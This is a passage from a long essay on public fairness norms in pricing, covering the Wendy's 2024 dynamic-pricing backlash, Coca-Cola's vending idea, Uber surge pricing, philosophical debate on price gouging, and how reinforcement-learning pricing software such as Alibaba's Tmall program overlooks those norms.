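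In February 2024, Rogelberg wrote in *Wendy's is going to implement Uber-style surge pricing for your Baconator* that Coca-Cola "introduced" the machine in the late 1990s and that consumers became resentful. Raghuram Iyengar, a marketing professor at Wharton, told her that the product failed because the price changes didn't resonate with customers. Reports from 1999 contradict this, since the company said at the time that it had no such machines in use. The difference matters because an abandoned plan, unlike a failed product, leaves no sales figures.

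### Wendy's, February 2024

Kirk Tanner had been chief executive of Wendy's for ten days when he spoke to analysts on February 15, 2024. He said the company would spend about $20 million to put digital menu boards in all its company-operated US restaurants by the end of 2025, and about $10 million over two years to improve the boards worldwide. As early as 2025, the company would start to test "more enhanced features like dynamic pricing," different offers for different times of day, menu changes made by artificial intelligence, and "suggestive selling" (prompting customers to add items). The remark takes up one sentence in Insider Monkey's *The Wendy's Company (NASDAQ:WEN) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024), in a long presentation that was mostly about breakfast, the mobile app and new restaurants. Tanner didn't say whether prices would rise at busy times.

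Ruggless (2024) reported the plan the same day in Nation's Restaurant News, a trade publication. But hardly anyone reacted until the week of February 26, when the New York Post picked up the remark and called it "surge pricing," according to Restaurant Business' *Wendy's now says it will not raise prices during busier periods*.

Wendy's had a chance to correct the impression on Monday, February 26, when a spokesperson answered questions from Fox Business. The spokesperson confirmed that the new boards would use dynamic pricing but, as TribLive noted, didn't mention that prices would only go down. On Tuesday, Rogelberg wrote in Fortune that items would cost more during busier times, as rides do on Uber and Lyft. Calls to boycott the chain spread on social media under the tag #BoycottWendys, according to a marketing professor's analysis in The Conversation.

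"This was misconstrued in some media reports," Wendy's said in a statement late on Tuesday, adding that it "would not raise prices when our customers are visiting us most." The boards might let it offer discounts more easily, particularly at slower times of day. The statement did not use the words "dynamic pricing." Restaurant Dive asked the company what the media had misconstrued and whether it still intended some form of dynamic pricing, but got no immediate answer.

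The complaint is partly fair. Dynamic pricing can lower prices as well as raise them, so journalists who wrote that lunch would cost more were guessing. Their guess was reasonable, though, because Tanner had presented the boards to investors as part of a plan to raise sales and profit margins, and the company ruled out increases only after the outcry had begun.

The denial didn't stop the criticism. On Wednesday morning, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that customers could pay more for lunch "even if the cost to Wendy's stays exactly the same," and called this "price gouging plain and simple" (Estrada, 2024, *Wendy's says 'dynamic pricing' is different from 'surge pricing'*). Tom Curtis, the president of Burger King in the United States, said he would never support "charging people more when they're hungry" (Ruggless, 2024, *Wendy's pays the price for comments on digital menuboard potential*).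 Burger King also ran a promotion with the slogan "No urge to surge," and Wendy's offered a $1 burger deal for a month.

The plan drew little reaction for eleven days after the earnings call. It was the same on February 26 as on February 15, but it had a new name and a new audience, since few customers read the restaurant trade press. These changes help explain what set people off, but we can't tell which mattered more. Analysts hearing "dynamic pricing" probably thought of revenue, whereas someone reading "surge pricing" may have remembered an expensive ride home.

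### What became of the menu boards

Wendy's kept the digital boards and installed them at more than 300 company-owned and franchised restaurants in 2024, according to Restaurant Dive. In 2025 Tanner said the company was on track to have digital boards and automated drive-thru ordering at over 500 restaurants by the end of the year. The company combined the boards with Fresh AI, its software for taking drive-thru orders, which can also recommend items to individual customers, CX Dive reported. These accounts describe faster ordering and more personal suggestions but no prices that change with the time of day, though they don't rule out that some restaurants tried such prices.

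By contrast, Wendy's best-known pricing decision since then was to introduce a permanent value menu in January 2026 with three fixed prices, $4, $6 and $8, according to Fortune (2026). A proposed class action accuses the company of conspiring with its franchisees to set and raise menu prices, according to CBS News' *Wendy's "pricing scheme" inflated menu prices, lawsuit alleges*, though the accusation isn't evidence that it did so.

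Other chains seem to have learned from the outcry. The founder of Juicer, which sells dynamic pricing to restaurants, said that brands kept telling him, "I don't want to become the next Wendy's," according to Entrepreneur's *These 3 Innovative Ideas Seemed Like the Future for Restaurant Franchises*. He was explaining why his product hadn't caught on, and had reason to blame customers' nervousness rather than their doubts about the product. But Taco Bell has been careful too. In 2026, when it tested menu boards that rearrange themselves for each car, it stressed that prices would not change during the test, according to invidis' *Dynamic and personalised* (2026). *McDonald's is reportedly using AI to "dynamically" price its burgers* (Bonk, 2026) suggests that McDonald's may be less cautious.

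### What the outcry cost

The 1999 reports on Coca-Cola contain no figure for lost sales, and it is hard to see how anyone could have produced one. Customers angry about the plan may have bought less Coke that autumn, but sales also depended on the weather, advertising and the supermarket price war.

Several measurements exist for Wendy's, but none is conclusive. YouGov, which regularly surveys consumers about brands, found that more people were talking about Wendy's after the news and that its net Buzz score fell sharply. The score, which runs from −100 to +100, is the balance between good and bad things people have heard about a brand. The drop shows that the bad news had reached people, but those who heard it may have kept eating at Wendy's. YouGov cautioned that the long-term effect was not yet known.

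Investors hardly reacted. The Conversation's professor found that the share price stayed roughly stable after February 26, and it rose by nearly 2 percent on February 28, the day after the denial, according to MarketBeat's *Wendy's Walks Back Surge Pricing Talk After Social Media Grilling*. A one-day rise of that size could have many causes. Even if the denial caused it, investors may have been relieved that the argument was over, or pleased with the free publicity, or they may never have expected much money from dynamic pricing.

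Sales are the most important measure. In the first quarter of 2024, sales at established US restaurants rose by 0.6 percent from a year earlier, according to Insider Monkey's *The Wendy's Company (NASDAQ:WEN) Q1 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024). Fewer customers came, and they paid higher prices. But Tanner said that the comparison with the previous year improved each month, so March, the first full month after the outcry, was better than January or February. He also said that Wendy's kept its share of visits to hamburger chains. That share is more informative because it wouldn't change if something kept people away from all burger restaurants equally.

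A small boycott could have occurred without being noticeable in these figures. The outcry began with about five of the quarter's thirteen weeks left. If it had driven away 2 percent of customers during all five, the customer count for the whole quarter would have fallen by less than 0.8 percent. In the same weeks, Wendy's was advertising breakfast more heavily, selling burgers for $1 and promoting itself during the college basketball tournament, which would have brought customers in. A large and lasting loss of customers would have shown up in the figures unless something else offset it. In their prepared remarks on that call, neither Tanner nor the finance chief mentioned dynamic pricing.

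Later figures are no easier to interpret. In the summer of 2024, Wendy's was gaining favor with people in their teens and twenties, who liked its chicken and its low prices, according to The Harris Poll. Sales at its established restaurants fell by 3.6 percent in the second quarter of 2025, but consumers were cutting back on spending in general. Company-wide sales fell by 3.5 percent in 2025, according to Fortune. If the February 2024 remark about dynamic pricing caused this decline, it is unclear why customers waited more than a year to leave.

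The contrast with the catalog experiment, in which disappointed customers ordered less for more than two years, may be weaker than it looks, because those customers had actually paid the higher price. In 2024, people were angry at Wendy's about a price it had not charged them, and within two days of the headlines the company promised not to charge it.

### Both plans under the dual-entitlement rule

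Ivester never gave a hot-weather price in the passages that American journalists quoted, so suppose it was $1.00. The reference price is 75 cents, which regular customers know because the machine displays it. Write *c* for the cost of supplying a can. Heat leaves *c* almost unchanged. A machine in the sun may use slightly more electricity, and a driver may have to refill it sooner, but Ivester mentioned neither. The rule allows an increase only if

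*1.00 − c ≤ 0.75 − c*

which is false whatever *c* is. The buyer loses 25 cents and Coca-Cola and its bottler gain 25 cents. The cause of the increase also counts against it, since it is simply that the buyer is hotter and thirstier than usual.

Pepsi's objection adds a factor missing from the inequality, which is how often people would pay the higher price. In a cool city it would apply on a few days each year, and in a hot one it would apply all summer. People in the hot city might eventually have come to regard $1.00 as the normal price, and would then have had less to complain about on any given day than visitors from the north.

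Suppose a Wendy's burger normally costs $6 but would cost $7 at lunchtime. Most customers know the normal price, or at least look at it. According to Rogelberg, four in five US restaurant-goers in a 2023 survey by Capterra, a software review company, said they checked menu prices before deciding what to order. The ingredients cost the same at noon as at three o'clock. Labor, if anything, costs less per burger at lunchtime, because the crew's wages are spread over more meals. The increase therefore exceeds what costs would justify by $1, or by slightly more if customers count wages.

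Senator Warren's complaint that the price could rise while the cost stayed the same is the inequality in plain English. Senator Robert Casey (2024) made the same point in a February 28 letter to Tanner, writing that a Frosty milkshake costs Wendy's the same at any time of day and should therefore cost customers the same. He added that workers and parents can't rearrange their shifts and school days to eat when prices are low. This second argument is about captive customers, like the tenant whose landlord knew he wouldn't move.

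Casey also worried that the price might change while a customer was waiting in the drive-thru lane. Her reference price could then be the one on the board when she joined the line, at most fifteen minutes earlier, and she could hardly leave with cars in front of and behind her. A seller could easily avoid this by fixing the price for anyone already in line, but she would still be paying more than last week.

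The rule clearly gives the right answer in both cases, but they are a weak test of it. People chose these two episodes as examples because the public had objected, and a rule that forbids every demand-driven price increase would fit any example chosen that way.

### Would a discount have passed?

Both companies tried to present the increase as a discount. Before the outcry had fully begun, Baskin suggested to the New York Times that a machine in an office building might charge less in the evening, when fewer people passed it. This didn't help, because the same article opened with a machine that raised prices in hot weather. Wendy's defended itself mainly by pointing to discounts, but Casey remained suspicious and asked what would stop the company from raising its base prices and then offering "misleading 'discounts' throughout the day."

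His question distinguishes between two plans that sound identical when a company describes them. The table shows three ways to announce different prices for the $6 burger.

| What the company announces | Lunchtime price | Price at other times | Does the lunchtime price pass for someone used to $6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $1 surcharge at lunchtime | $7 | $6 | No |
| A new regular price of $7, with $1 off outside lunchtime | $7 | $6 | No |
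| The old regular price of $6, with $1 off in slow hours | $6 | $5 | Yes |

The plans in the top two rows have identical prices. The discount wording would have won over some people, as it did with golfers and buyers of the scarce car. But the car dealer whom people judged leniently had only ended a discount from an existing list price. Wendy's would have had to invent a $7 regular price that nobody had paid. Newcomers might have accepted it, but regular customers would have remembered paying $6. So the same schedule, announced as an off-peak discount, would probably have caused less anger but still failed with many of Wendy's most frequent customers.

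The plan in the bottom row passes because nobody pays more than before. Restaurants have long offered early-bird specials and happy hours on these terms, as Restaurant Business pointed out. This plan is also the only one of the three that fits the company's promise not to raise prices at busy times.

A discount in slow hours is less attractive to the seller, however. Suppose a burger costs $3 to make and a restaurant sells 50 of them in the slow hours at $6 each, for a profit of $150. At $5 each, it makes only $2 per burger and has to sell 75, or 50% more, to earn the same amount. A $1 lunchtime surcharge, by contrast, brings in an extra dollar from every customer who doesn't leave. A company that wants dynamic pricing to raise its profit margin will therefore be tempted by surcharges, which customers dislike.

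The acceptable plan can also become one of the others over time. In the last quarter of 2023, higher menu prices were adding about 4.5 percent to the average bill at the company's own US restaurants. At that rate, a $6 burger reaches $7 in about three and a half years. A chain that introduced a slow-hours discount today and let only the lunchtime price rise with inflation would eventually have a large gap between the two prices, without ever announcing a surcharge. The rule would allow this if the chain's costs rose as fast as its lunchtime price. If costs rose more slowly, the increase would break the rule, but customers would find that very hard to notice.

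### Anger at a plan

A seller usually learns that a price is too high when customers stop buying. Neither company could learn this way, because customers reacted to a sentence in a magazine and a sentence on a conference call, and there were no sales at the new prices to analyze. The software described earlier estimates *D(p, x)*, the number of units that would sell at each price, from past purchases. Even twenty years of perfect sales records at Wendy's would have included no purchases made at surge prices or by customers who had just read about them.

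A small price test would have helped only partly. It might have shown how many people walk past a machine that charges $1.00, but not how they would react to the chairman's explanation of why the price was fair. A newspaper that discovered the test could also have started the same outcry. A survey before the announcement was a more obvious precaution. Before Wendy's made its announcement, over half of 900 restaurant-goers had already said in the Capterra survey that dynamic pricing was the same as price gouging.

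The professor writing in The Conversation argues instead that Wendy's should have kept quiet for longer. Tanner told investors about the idea at least nine months before customers needed to hear of it, presumably to impress shareholders. The professor also wonders whether the company staged the episode to find out if it could get away with an increase, but calls the thought cynical and offers no evidence. A later announcement would have spared Wendy's an argument about something it might never have done, but it wouldn't have made a $7 lunchtime burger acceptable to someone who had paid $6 for it the week before.

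### The price increases that nobody wrote about

These two episodes are famous because people protested, so they don't show that customers always punish sellers for charging more when demand is high. When a seller raises prices and nobody minds, journalists have nothing to report, and no one cites the case 25 years later. This is a selection problem, in which whether we hear of a case depends on how it turned out.

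Suppose 500 restaurant chains charged more at lunchtime and five of them, or 1 percent, angered the public. Newspapers would cover only those five, so readers would see the same stories as if only five chains had ever raised lunchtime prices and all five had angered the public.

Wendy's itself had raised prices without attracting much notice. Its prices rose by 18.9 percent in 2022, according to a MoneyGeek estimate cited by Rogelberg (2024) in *Wendy's insists its trial with 'dynamic pricing' is all about prices going down*. People were complaining about the cost of fast food in general, but that increase didn't make "the next Wendy's" a byword in the restaurant trade. According to The Conversation, Starbucks raised its prices three times in the roughly four months to February 2022, blamed inflation and met little resistance.

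These cases don't contradict the norm, because costs were rising and the norm allows sellers to pass them on. The first quarter of 2024 is harder to reconcile with it. Wendy's earlier price increases were still adding more than 3 percent to the average bill. Mainly for that reason, the profit margin at the company's own US restaurants rose from 14.7 to 15.3 percent of sales, despite higher wages and the loss of some customers. On an order whose price rose from $10 to $10.30, the restaurant's average profit would have risen from $1.47 to about $1.58.

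Under a strict reading of the dual-entitlement rule, those extra 11 cents were unfair, at least to anyone who took the year before as the reference. But customers couldn't see them. They knew prices were rising everywhere and assumed, or at least couldn't disprove, that Wendy's costs were rising just as fast. So people were paying higher prices at Wendy's in the same quarter in which they threatened to boycott it over an increase that never came.

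Sellers who hold back because they fear a backlash are also missing from the record. A chain that decides against variable pricing after seeing the reaction to Wendy's announces nothing, so outsiders can't tell its restraint from a lack of interest. If every seller followed the norm, there would be no episodes to study. Counting protests could therefore understate the norm's strength where sellers follow it most.

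To find out how often customers punish demand-driven price increases, a researcher would have to start with price records rather than news stories. She could choose a few hundred restaurants before knowing which had drawn complaints, record their prices at noon and three o'clock for a year or two, and then look for complaints and lost customers. The study of digital shelf labels started with prices in this way, but it found so few surges that customers had almost none to punish.

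## Whether the norm deserves to be obeyed

A seller who follows the norm gives up revenue, but buyers can lose from it too. If a store holds its price down during a shortage, some people who badly want the product go home without it, and nobody has an extra reason to bring in more. Many economists therefore think the norm is a mistake, even if sellers are wise to follow it.

### What a low price does in a shortage

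Suppose the hardware store has 50 snow shovels on the morning after the storm, and 80 people want one at $15. The first 50 to arrive get them. Some of them could have borrowed a neighbor's shovel, while a nurse who would gladly have paid $40 finishes her shift at noon and finds none left. At $20, perhaps 30 of the 80 decide to manage without one, and the nurse gets her shovel. A queue at dawn would also favor the people who want a shovel most, but it wastes their time, whereas the extra $5 at least goes to the store.

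Low prices also encourage people to take more than they need. In an example from the economist Michael Giberson, quoted in *A Price Theory of Price Gouging* (Kominers and Dworczak, 2025), a family that has fled its home may book two hotel rooms at a capped rate when it would have squeezed into one at a higher rate, leaving fewer rooms for evacuees who arrive later. Resellers also take advantage of low prices. Feldman told Foster that artists who underprice their tickets don't make them cheap, because scalpers pocket the difference.

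The prospect of a higher price can also affect how much a store stocks. *Price Gouging, Ethics, Markets, and the Corrupting Influence of Econ 101* includes an exercise about two shovel stores, one of which charges the same price, somewhere between $15 and $20, whatever the weather. That store carries fewer shovels, because a shovel that sells only after a heavy snowfall may sit in the storeroom all winter, and the chance to sell it for $20 makes it worth stocking.

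### Uber with and without surge pricing

Ride-hailing is a good test of these claims because drivers choose when to work, and a higher fare might attract more of them within minutes. In *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, Jonathan Hall, Cory Kendrick and Chris Nosko compared two busy nights in New York. Uber supplied the data and employed Hall and Kendrick. Nosko, a professor at the University of Chicago, received access to the data but no payment. Fortune (2015) reported that the study "tries to make the case" that surge pricing is good for passengers overall.

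After a sold-out Ariana Grande concert ended at Madison Square Garden on March 21, 2015, up to four times as many people as before opened the Uber app nearby. Uber raised fares for 35 of the next 75 minutes, by at most 80 percent. The number of drivers in the area as much as doubled. Passengers waited 2.6 minutes on average, and the share of requests that ended in a ride didn't fall.

On New Year's Eve, a technical fault switched off surge pricing across the city from 1:24 to 1:50 a.m. Near Madison Square Garden, fares fell from 2.7 times the standard rate to the standard rate, and far more people requested rides than drivers could carry. According to the paper, most riders got no ride. But in their summary on Uber's website, Hall and colleagues write that only 25 percent of requests went unfulfilled, though they also write that service got much worse, with waits rising to eight minutes.

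The outage is fairly good evidence that a low price causes a shortage, since the fault happened at random while demand was high. It is poor evidence about supply, because the fault also stopped Uber from recording how many drivers were working. The researchers could only say that the number "likely dwindled," though Business Insider's *These elegant charts show why Uber's hated surge pricing is actually a good thing* reported the drop as a fact. The researchers also concede that surge pricing may not have brought the extra drivers to the concert, because drivers who knew when it ended might have come anyway.

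The share of requests that end in a ride also makes surge pricing look better than it may be. Someone who sees a fare 80 percent above normal and closes the app has made no request, so she doesn't count as someone who failed to get a ride. She may not have minded taking the subway, or she may have walked home because she couldn't afford the fare. Hall and colleagues treat her closing the app as efficient in either case.

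Riders can still gain as a group from surge pricing. WashU Olin Business School's *Research finds Uber's surge pricing benefits customers and drivers* (2017) describes a theoretical model by Cachon, Daniels and Lobel in which surge pricing benefits consumers if taxis can't meet demand at busy times. On New Year's Eve, for example, riders who would otherwise find no ride can get one at a higher price.

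Surge fares may also break the dual-entitlement rule less often than riders suppose, since riders see the fare but not what the driver receives. Most of the increase goes to drivers, according to Hall and colleagues, and drivers want more money to work when they could be at a party themselves. If Uber keeps no more per ride than usual, the higher fare only covers a higher cost.

### Ice after a hurricane

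The moral argument is about disasters, where high prices do the most harm but may also do the most good. Philosophers often discuss a case from September 1996, when Hurricane Fran cut power in Raleigh, North Carolina, and food and insulin began to spoil in the heat. Four young men from Goldsboro, an hour away, rented two freezer trucks, bought 1,000 bags of ice at $1.70 each and began selling them in Raleigh for more than $8 each. Residents were angry but paid. The police confiscated the ice and fined the men under the state's price-gouging law.

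The philosopher Matt Zwolinski would defend such sellers. In *The Ethics of Price Gouging* (2008), he argues that price gouging should be legal, is often morally permissible, and needn't reflect badly on the seller's character. His best-known argument is the "nonworseness claim," which Giberson summarizes in *Price Gouging*. On this argument, the four men had every right to stay in Goldsboro, and by selling ice at $8 they helped people in Raleigh more than they would have by staying home, since anyone who thought $8 too much could refuse. If giving no help was permissible, giving some help at a high price must have been permissible too.

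Zwolinski allows that a virtuous seller might charge less than the market would bear. *Is Price Gouging Good* (2019) considers even that a mistake. A high price may exclude a poor person who needs ice, but a low price may let people with lesser needs buy it all before she arrives. If the second risk is greater, charging the lower price does more harm.

The nonworseness claim seems to permit too much, however. A boat captain who demands $1 million to pull a drowning man out of the water also leaves him better off than a captain who sails past, yet hardly anyone would call the demand permissible. The obvious explanation is that the captain had no right to sail past, and *Price gouging and the duty of easy rescue* (2020) applies this to price gouging. Sellers have a duty to help people in serious need when they can do so with little sacrifice, so refusing to trade isn't always permissible. The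 paper distinguishes corporations from individual entrepreneurs. A supermarket chain with ice already in Raleigh could probably have helped more easily than four men who had to rent trucks and drive into a disaster area.

Jeremy Snyder, another philosopher, accepts much of the economics. In a passage that Giberson quotes, he concedes that critics must confront "the positive moral value of the efficiencies" that price increases create. *What's the Matter with Price Gouging?* (2009) argues that gouging is wrong because it fails to respect persons, since a seller who charges what the market will bear undercuts equitable access to goods that people need. Snyder would have merchants limit both their price increases and the amount each customer can buy. Limiting purchases keeps the first few customers from buying the whole supply at the low price.

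His answer to the nonworseness claim, as Giberson reads it, depends on the seller's motives and character over the long run. Presumably someone who stays home today may help others next month, while a seller who treats each emergency as an opportunity shows a lasting indifference to the people in it. Giberson, who sides with Zwolinski, thinks this has little to do with whether raising the price is itself wrong. That seems fair, at least on this point, since the men's characters made no difference to who got the ice.

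Zwolinski (2009), in *Price Gouging, Non-Worseness, and Distributive Justice*, replied that market prices have to be compared with the available alternatives, and that Snyder's alternative would be less just. Rationing might give the ice to different people, but it would not bring more ice to Raleigh. Snyder (2009) answered that efficiency matters, but only as a means to everyone having enough of the goods essential to a minimally flourishing life. A market that supplies plenty of ice to those who can pay may still fail to achieve that.

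Snyder's argument covers only essentials, so it doesn't support everything the norm forbids. It gives no reason to object to a surcharge for a Saturday night table or a higher price for one variety of apple.

The political philosopher Michael Sandel raises a different objection in *Justice*, which opens with price gouging in Florida after a hurricane in 2004. He argues that greed is a vice, especially when it makes people oblivious to others' suffering, and that a good society discourages it in a crisis because people should pull together. The doll auction in the Canadian surveys fits this view, since most respondents stopped objecting when the money went to charity. But if the law forces every seller to hold prices down, nobody can tell which sellers are generous and which are only obeying the law. Sandel's objection is also hard to apply to an algorithm, because software can't be greedy.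 Any vice would belong to the people who chose its objective.

### What a dollar is worth to the buyer

Zwolinski points out that people will pay more for a generator after a storm because they need it more. That is true of each person, but the person who pays most may not need it most, because a rich person gives up less by spending the same sum. Suppose a lawyer would pay $500 for the last generator to keep her wine cool, and a cleaner would pay $300 to run his mother's medical equipment. The lawyer would get the generator in a market, but if an extra dollar matters three times as much to the cleaner, it is worth 900 units of welfare to him and 500 to her.

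Kominers and Dworczak build this difference into an economic definition of price gouging, which occurs when a price below the one that balances supply and demand would increase the total welfare of buyers and sellers. They assume that buyers who still want the product at the lower price have equal chances of getting it. A small price cut then transfers money from sellers to buyers, which increases welfare if buyers need the money more. It also creates a shortage, so some people who would have benefited from the product miss out.

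Write *N* for the number of units sold, *B* and *S* for what an extra dollar is worth on average to the buyers and sellers, *p* for the price, *e* for the elasticities of supply and demand added together (both as positive numbers), and *G* for the total welfare buyers gain from their purchases after paying for them. In slightly simplified notation, cutting the price increases welfare if

*N(B − S) > eG/p*

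Suppose a store sells 100 bottles of hand sanitizer at $10 each. An extra dollar is worth 1 unit of welfare to its owners and 1.5 to its customers, who gain 800 units from their purchases. The left side, the net gain from shifting a dollar per bottle from the owners to the customers, is 50. If supply is fixed and the elasticity of demand is 0.5, the right side is 40, so a slightly lower price would be better. But if the elasticity of supply is 1, *e* rises to 1.5 and the right side to 120, so the same price cut would do more harm than good.

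The case for holding prices down is strongest when supply can't increase quickly, buyers have no good substitute, poor people need the product, and richer sellers are charging far more than their costs. Sanitizer at the start of the pandemic may have met these conditions. Kominers and Dworczak think ordinary groceries rarely do, except during extreme shocks. The case weakens even for sanitizer as a shortage continues and factories have time to expand.

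A lower price is also a clumsy way to help the poor. Cutting a $50 bottle to $40 saves $10 for every buyer who would have paid $50, but does nothing for someone who can't afford $40. Kominers and Dworczak say that the best arrangement usually combines a rationed supply at a subsidized price with further units at the market price. Their conclusions also depend on comparing what a dollar is worth to different people, which nobody can measure directly. (The dispute has reached regulators. New York's attorney general has issued a staff report making an economic case for price-gouging laws, which R Street Institute's *New York’s Failed Economic Case for Price-Gouging Enforcement* calls thin and one-sided.)

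The public's norm doesn't follow this reasoning closely. Most Canadian respondents thought it fair for a landlord to pass on his costs even to a tenant who would have to move out, and Kahneman and colleagues remark that such rules "do not reflect distributional concerns." The LPE Project's *On Price Gouging and the Non-Ideal Theory of Fair Price* argues that high prices during a disruption raise questions of fairness even when costs have risen, because they hurt vulnerable people just as much. A seller could therefore obey the norm and still leave the poorest customers without food.

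### Acting for the owner

A seller who thinks the norm is misguided must still decide whether to follow it. On one view, the norm matters only because it affects long-run profit. Owners hire managers to earn money for them, customers who dislike a price can go elsewhere, and legislators can ban what they won't tolerate. A manager who keeps prices lower than long-run profit or the law requires is spending the owner's money on her own idea of fairness, and may also be causing a shortage. Okun's innkeeper fits this view because he treats his guests fairly in order to keep them.

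If firms follow the norm only when customers can punish them, the customers with the fewest alternatives get the least protection. A landlord with this attitude would raise the rent of a tenant who has just taken a job nearby, the increase that the Canadian respondents condemned most. Kahneman and colleagues contrast this profit view with a "more radical assumption," which they found among the public, that some firms behave fairly even when nobody can punish them.

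A second view is that someone who sets prices for an owner has no authority to break the norm if the owner wouldn't knowingly break it herself. Suppose the innkeeper goes away for a week and tells a clerk to get the best rates he can. A flood closes the highway, and the clerk charges stranded families $300 for a $100 room. The innkeeper is appalled when she returns. The clerk followed her instructions, but she was thinking of festivals and slow Tuesdays, not floods, when she gave them. An instruction to maximize revenue is usually shorthand that leaves out many things the owner would never do.

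This argument holds even if the norm is wrong or customers don't notice when someone breaks it. The clerk would have exceeded his authority even if every family had paid cheerfully. Without judging whether the norm is right, he can recognize that the owner might care about a decision she hasn't considered, and telephone her.

But the argument rules out only the prices that the owner morally objects to. Ivester thought a higher price for Coke in hot weather was fair, and anyone setting prices for him could have claimed his approval. If an owner avoids unfair prices only because she fears losing customers, the mandate requires nothing that long-run profit doesn't. A large company has thousands of shareholders, who probably disagree, and nobody has asked them what they think. And if Snyder is right, an owner's permission doesn't make it acceptable to price poor families out of a shelter.

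### Whether a majority can be wrong

Disagreement about the owner's wishes would matter less if a widely held norm had its own authority. The surveys give some reason to doubt that it does. Kahneman and colleagues say the reference transaction serves as a standard "because it is normal, not necessarily because it is just," and people can grow used to terms they once resented. Fewer people also objected to the car dealer's $200 increase when it ended a discount, but it would be strange if the morality of charging $200 more depended on which price the dealer had printed on the list.

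A convention can still create obligations even if its origin is arbitrary. Regular customers who stopped comparing prices did so because they trusted the store not to exploit them. A store that encouraged this trust has a reason to honor it, much as people have a reason to keep a promise they didn't have to make. The reason is weaker for sellers like the men from Goldsboro, who had no regular customers in Raleigh.

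People's dislike of prices they consider unfair also affects their welfare. Kominers and Dworczak cite an experiment by Holz, Jiménez-Durán and Laguna-Müggenburg in which many participants were willing to pay to report sellers they thought charged unfair prices for masks and sanitizer. If a higher price makes a thousand customers resentful, an economist who considers only who gets the shovels leaves out that resentment. But the resentment can lessen when people change their minds.

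Elias and colleagues found that respondents accepted price surges more readily, and wanted less regulation, when the survey drew attention to the trade-offs between controlled and uncontrolled prices. Acceptance was also higher if the surge ultimately improved access to the product. This suggests that some people object because they haven't thought about shortages, not because they have weighed them and still prefer a low price. However, these were survey responses, and customers who have to pay the higher price may be less receptive to the same information.

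### Obeying, pricing or explaining

An owner who uses a pricing algorithm has to settle these disagreements at least roughly in advance. She can have the program obey the norm, count a breach as a cost, or charge more and explain why. The best choice depends partly on what she is selling.

If a seller has the only ice in a flooded town and no more can arrive for three days, raising the price won't increase the supply. She has good reason to have her pricing program obey the norm and hold the price steady. She also needs to limit how many bags each customer can buy, as Snyder recommends, which a program that controls only prices can't do.

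If an owner cares only about long-run profit, she should have the program treat a breach as a cost and weigh it against the extra revenue. The program would then leave prices alone where customers might defect and raise them where customers are stuck. Someone who accepts the argument from the owner's mandate would want the program to stop before breaking the norm and ask her, since it can't infer her permission from an instruction to maximize revenue. She might agree to dearer rooms during a festival but refuse them during a flood. (Whether to enforce her answer with a hard limit or a penalty term is a separate, more technical choice.)

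Explaining a price increase is most likely to work where the higher price brings in more supply, or at least directs it to people who need it. Feldman told Foster that firms succeed when they announce their pricing rules in advance and commit to them, and that ride-hailing companies cap surge fares in emergencies. By contrast, fans who waited hours to buy Oasis tickets in 2024 were not warned that prices could change, and found at checkout that tickets advertised at £135 cost more than £350.

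The explanation also has to be true. Uber can reasonably tell riders that higher fares encourage drivers to work on New Year's Eve, though its own study doesn't prove how many respond. A hardware store with 50 shovels and no delivery until Thursday can't truthfully say that charging $20 will bring in more shovels by tonight. It can say that a higher price leaves some for later customers, but a limit of one per customer might achieve much the same.

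## Why a pricing algorithm does not see the norm

A typical pricing program raises prices whenever its estimates favor an increase, so an owner who wants it to forgo some increases has to design it that way. Many companies now leave at least part of the pricing decision to software. In a 2025 survey of more than 2,200 business leaders, 28 percent said they used AI for "real-time price optimization," the Los Angeles Times reports.

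Companies rarely publish the details of their pricing software, but employees of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba did. *Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that priced thousands of products on the shopping site Tmall in experiments that began in July 2018. In reinforcement learning, a program takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts toward actions that earn more of it. Here the action was setting a product's price for the day. The researchers say the program clearly outperformed the company's own pricing specialists. They studied revenue, not fairness, but they give enough detail to work out what such a program could learn about a price that customers resent.

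### A reward that leaves out lost customers

Liu and colleagues used a product's daily revenue per viewer as the reward for their pricing algorithm. They rejected total daily revenue, the obvious choice, because the number of visitors varies so much that it hides the effect of the price. For everyday goods that sell quickly, they used the change in revenue per viewer since an earlier day.

Suppose 1,000 people view a product and spend $5,000 on it, an average of $5 per visitor. A price increase then annoys some regular customers enough that they stop visiting, and the remaining 900 people spend $4,770, or $5.30 per visitor. The program's reward, revenue per visitor, has risen by 6 percent, while total revenue has fallen by almost 5 percent. The program receives visitor numbers as an input, but its reward doesn't fall when a customer never comes back.

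The program adds up rewards over future days, giving later ones less weight, so it can learn to save scarce stock for a better week. But it prices each product separately. If resentful customers also buy less of other products, as in the catalog experiment, the program doesn't count that loss against the price that caused it.

A seller could use total revenue instead, but the usual formula still covers only the sale at hand. In *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing*, Kallus and Zhou (2020) write the objective for personalized pricing as expected price times demand, much like the innkeeper's *p × D(p, x)*, where *x* is the customer's characteristics, and call this problem "myopic."

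### Prices that nobody charged

A program can estimate how customers respond to a price only from prices already charged, and there are often few of these. *Optimal Pricing with a Single Point* (2021) notes that a seller's recent records may contain only one price. *A Tale of Two Cities* (2024) notes that businesses set prices for operational or commercial reasons, not to test the whole range of prices, so the most profitable price may be missing from the records.

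Fairness norms widen the gap in the sales records, because managers avoided the prices that customers would have resented. Suppose the records of one of the French bakers show that price increases of 5 percent reduced sales by 2 percent. A program would predict the same small loss if she raised the price by 5 percent in August, while her competitor is away. But every increase in the records followed a rise in her costs, which is partly why customers accepted it, so the records don't show how customers would respond to an unfair increase.

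Two features kept the Tmall program close to what people had done before. It could only choose prices between each product's recent low and high. It also began by learning from past decisions made by human specialists and simple pricing rules, because early mistakes with real products would have cost money.

Limiting a pricing algorithm to the range of past prices prevents shockingly high prices, but not unfair ones. If a hardware store charged $20 for shovels last winter because the wholesale price had risen, the algorithm can charge $20 the morning after a snowstorm this winter, even if the store's costs haven't risen. Training the algorithm on managers' decisions doesn't preserve their restraint for long either. The algorithm copies the prices they charged but not their reasons, then searches for prices that earn a higher reward. It therefore treats a manager's decision to hold a price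 steady during a shortage as a mistake to correct.

Liu and colleagues did build one piece of the pricing managers' knowledge into the program. They let it change prices only once a day, an interval they chose with the managers' help, because rapid changes could damage a product's "price image." The program did not learn this limit from sales data.

### Facts missing from the inputs

The Tmall program received four kinds of information about each product: its price and discounts, its sales, the number of people viewing and buying it, and its competitive position, including customers' comments and how similar products were doing. None of these inputs records why demand has risen, how badly a buyer needs the product or what she paid last time. Complaints about an unfair price might appear in the comments, but only after customers have seen the price.

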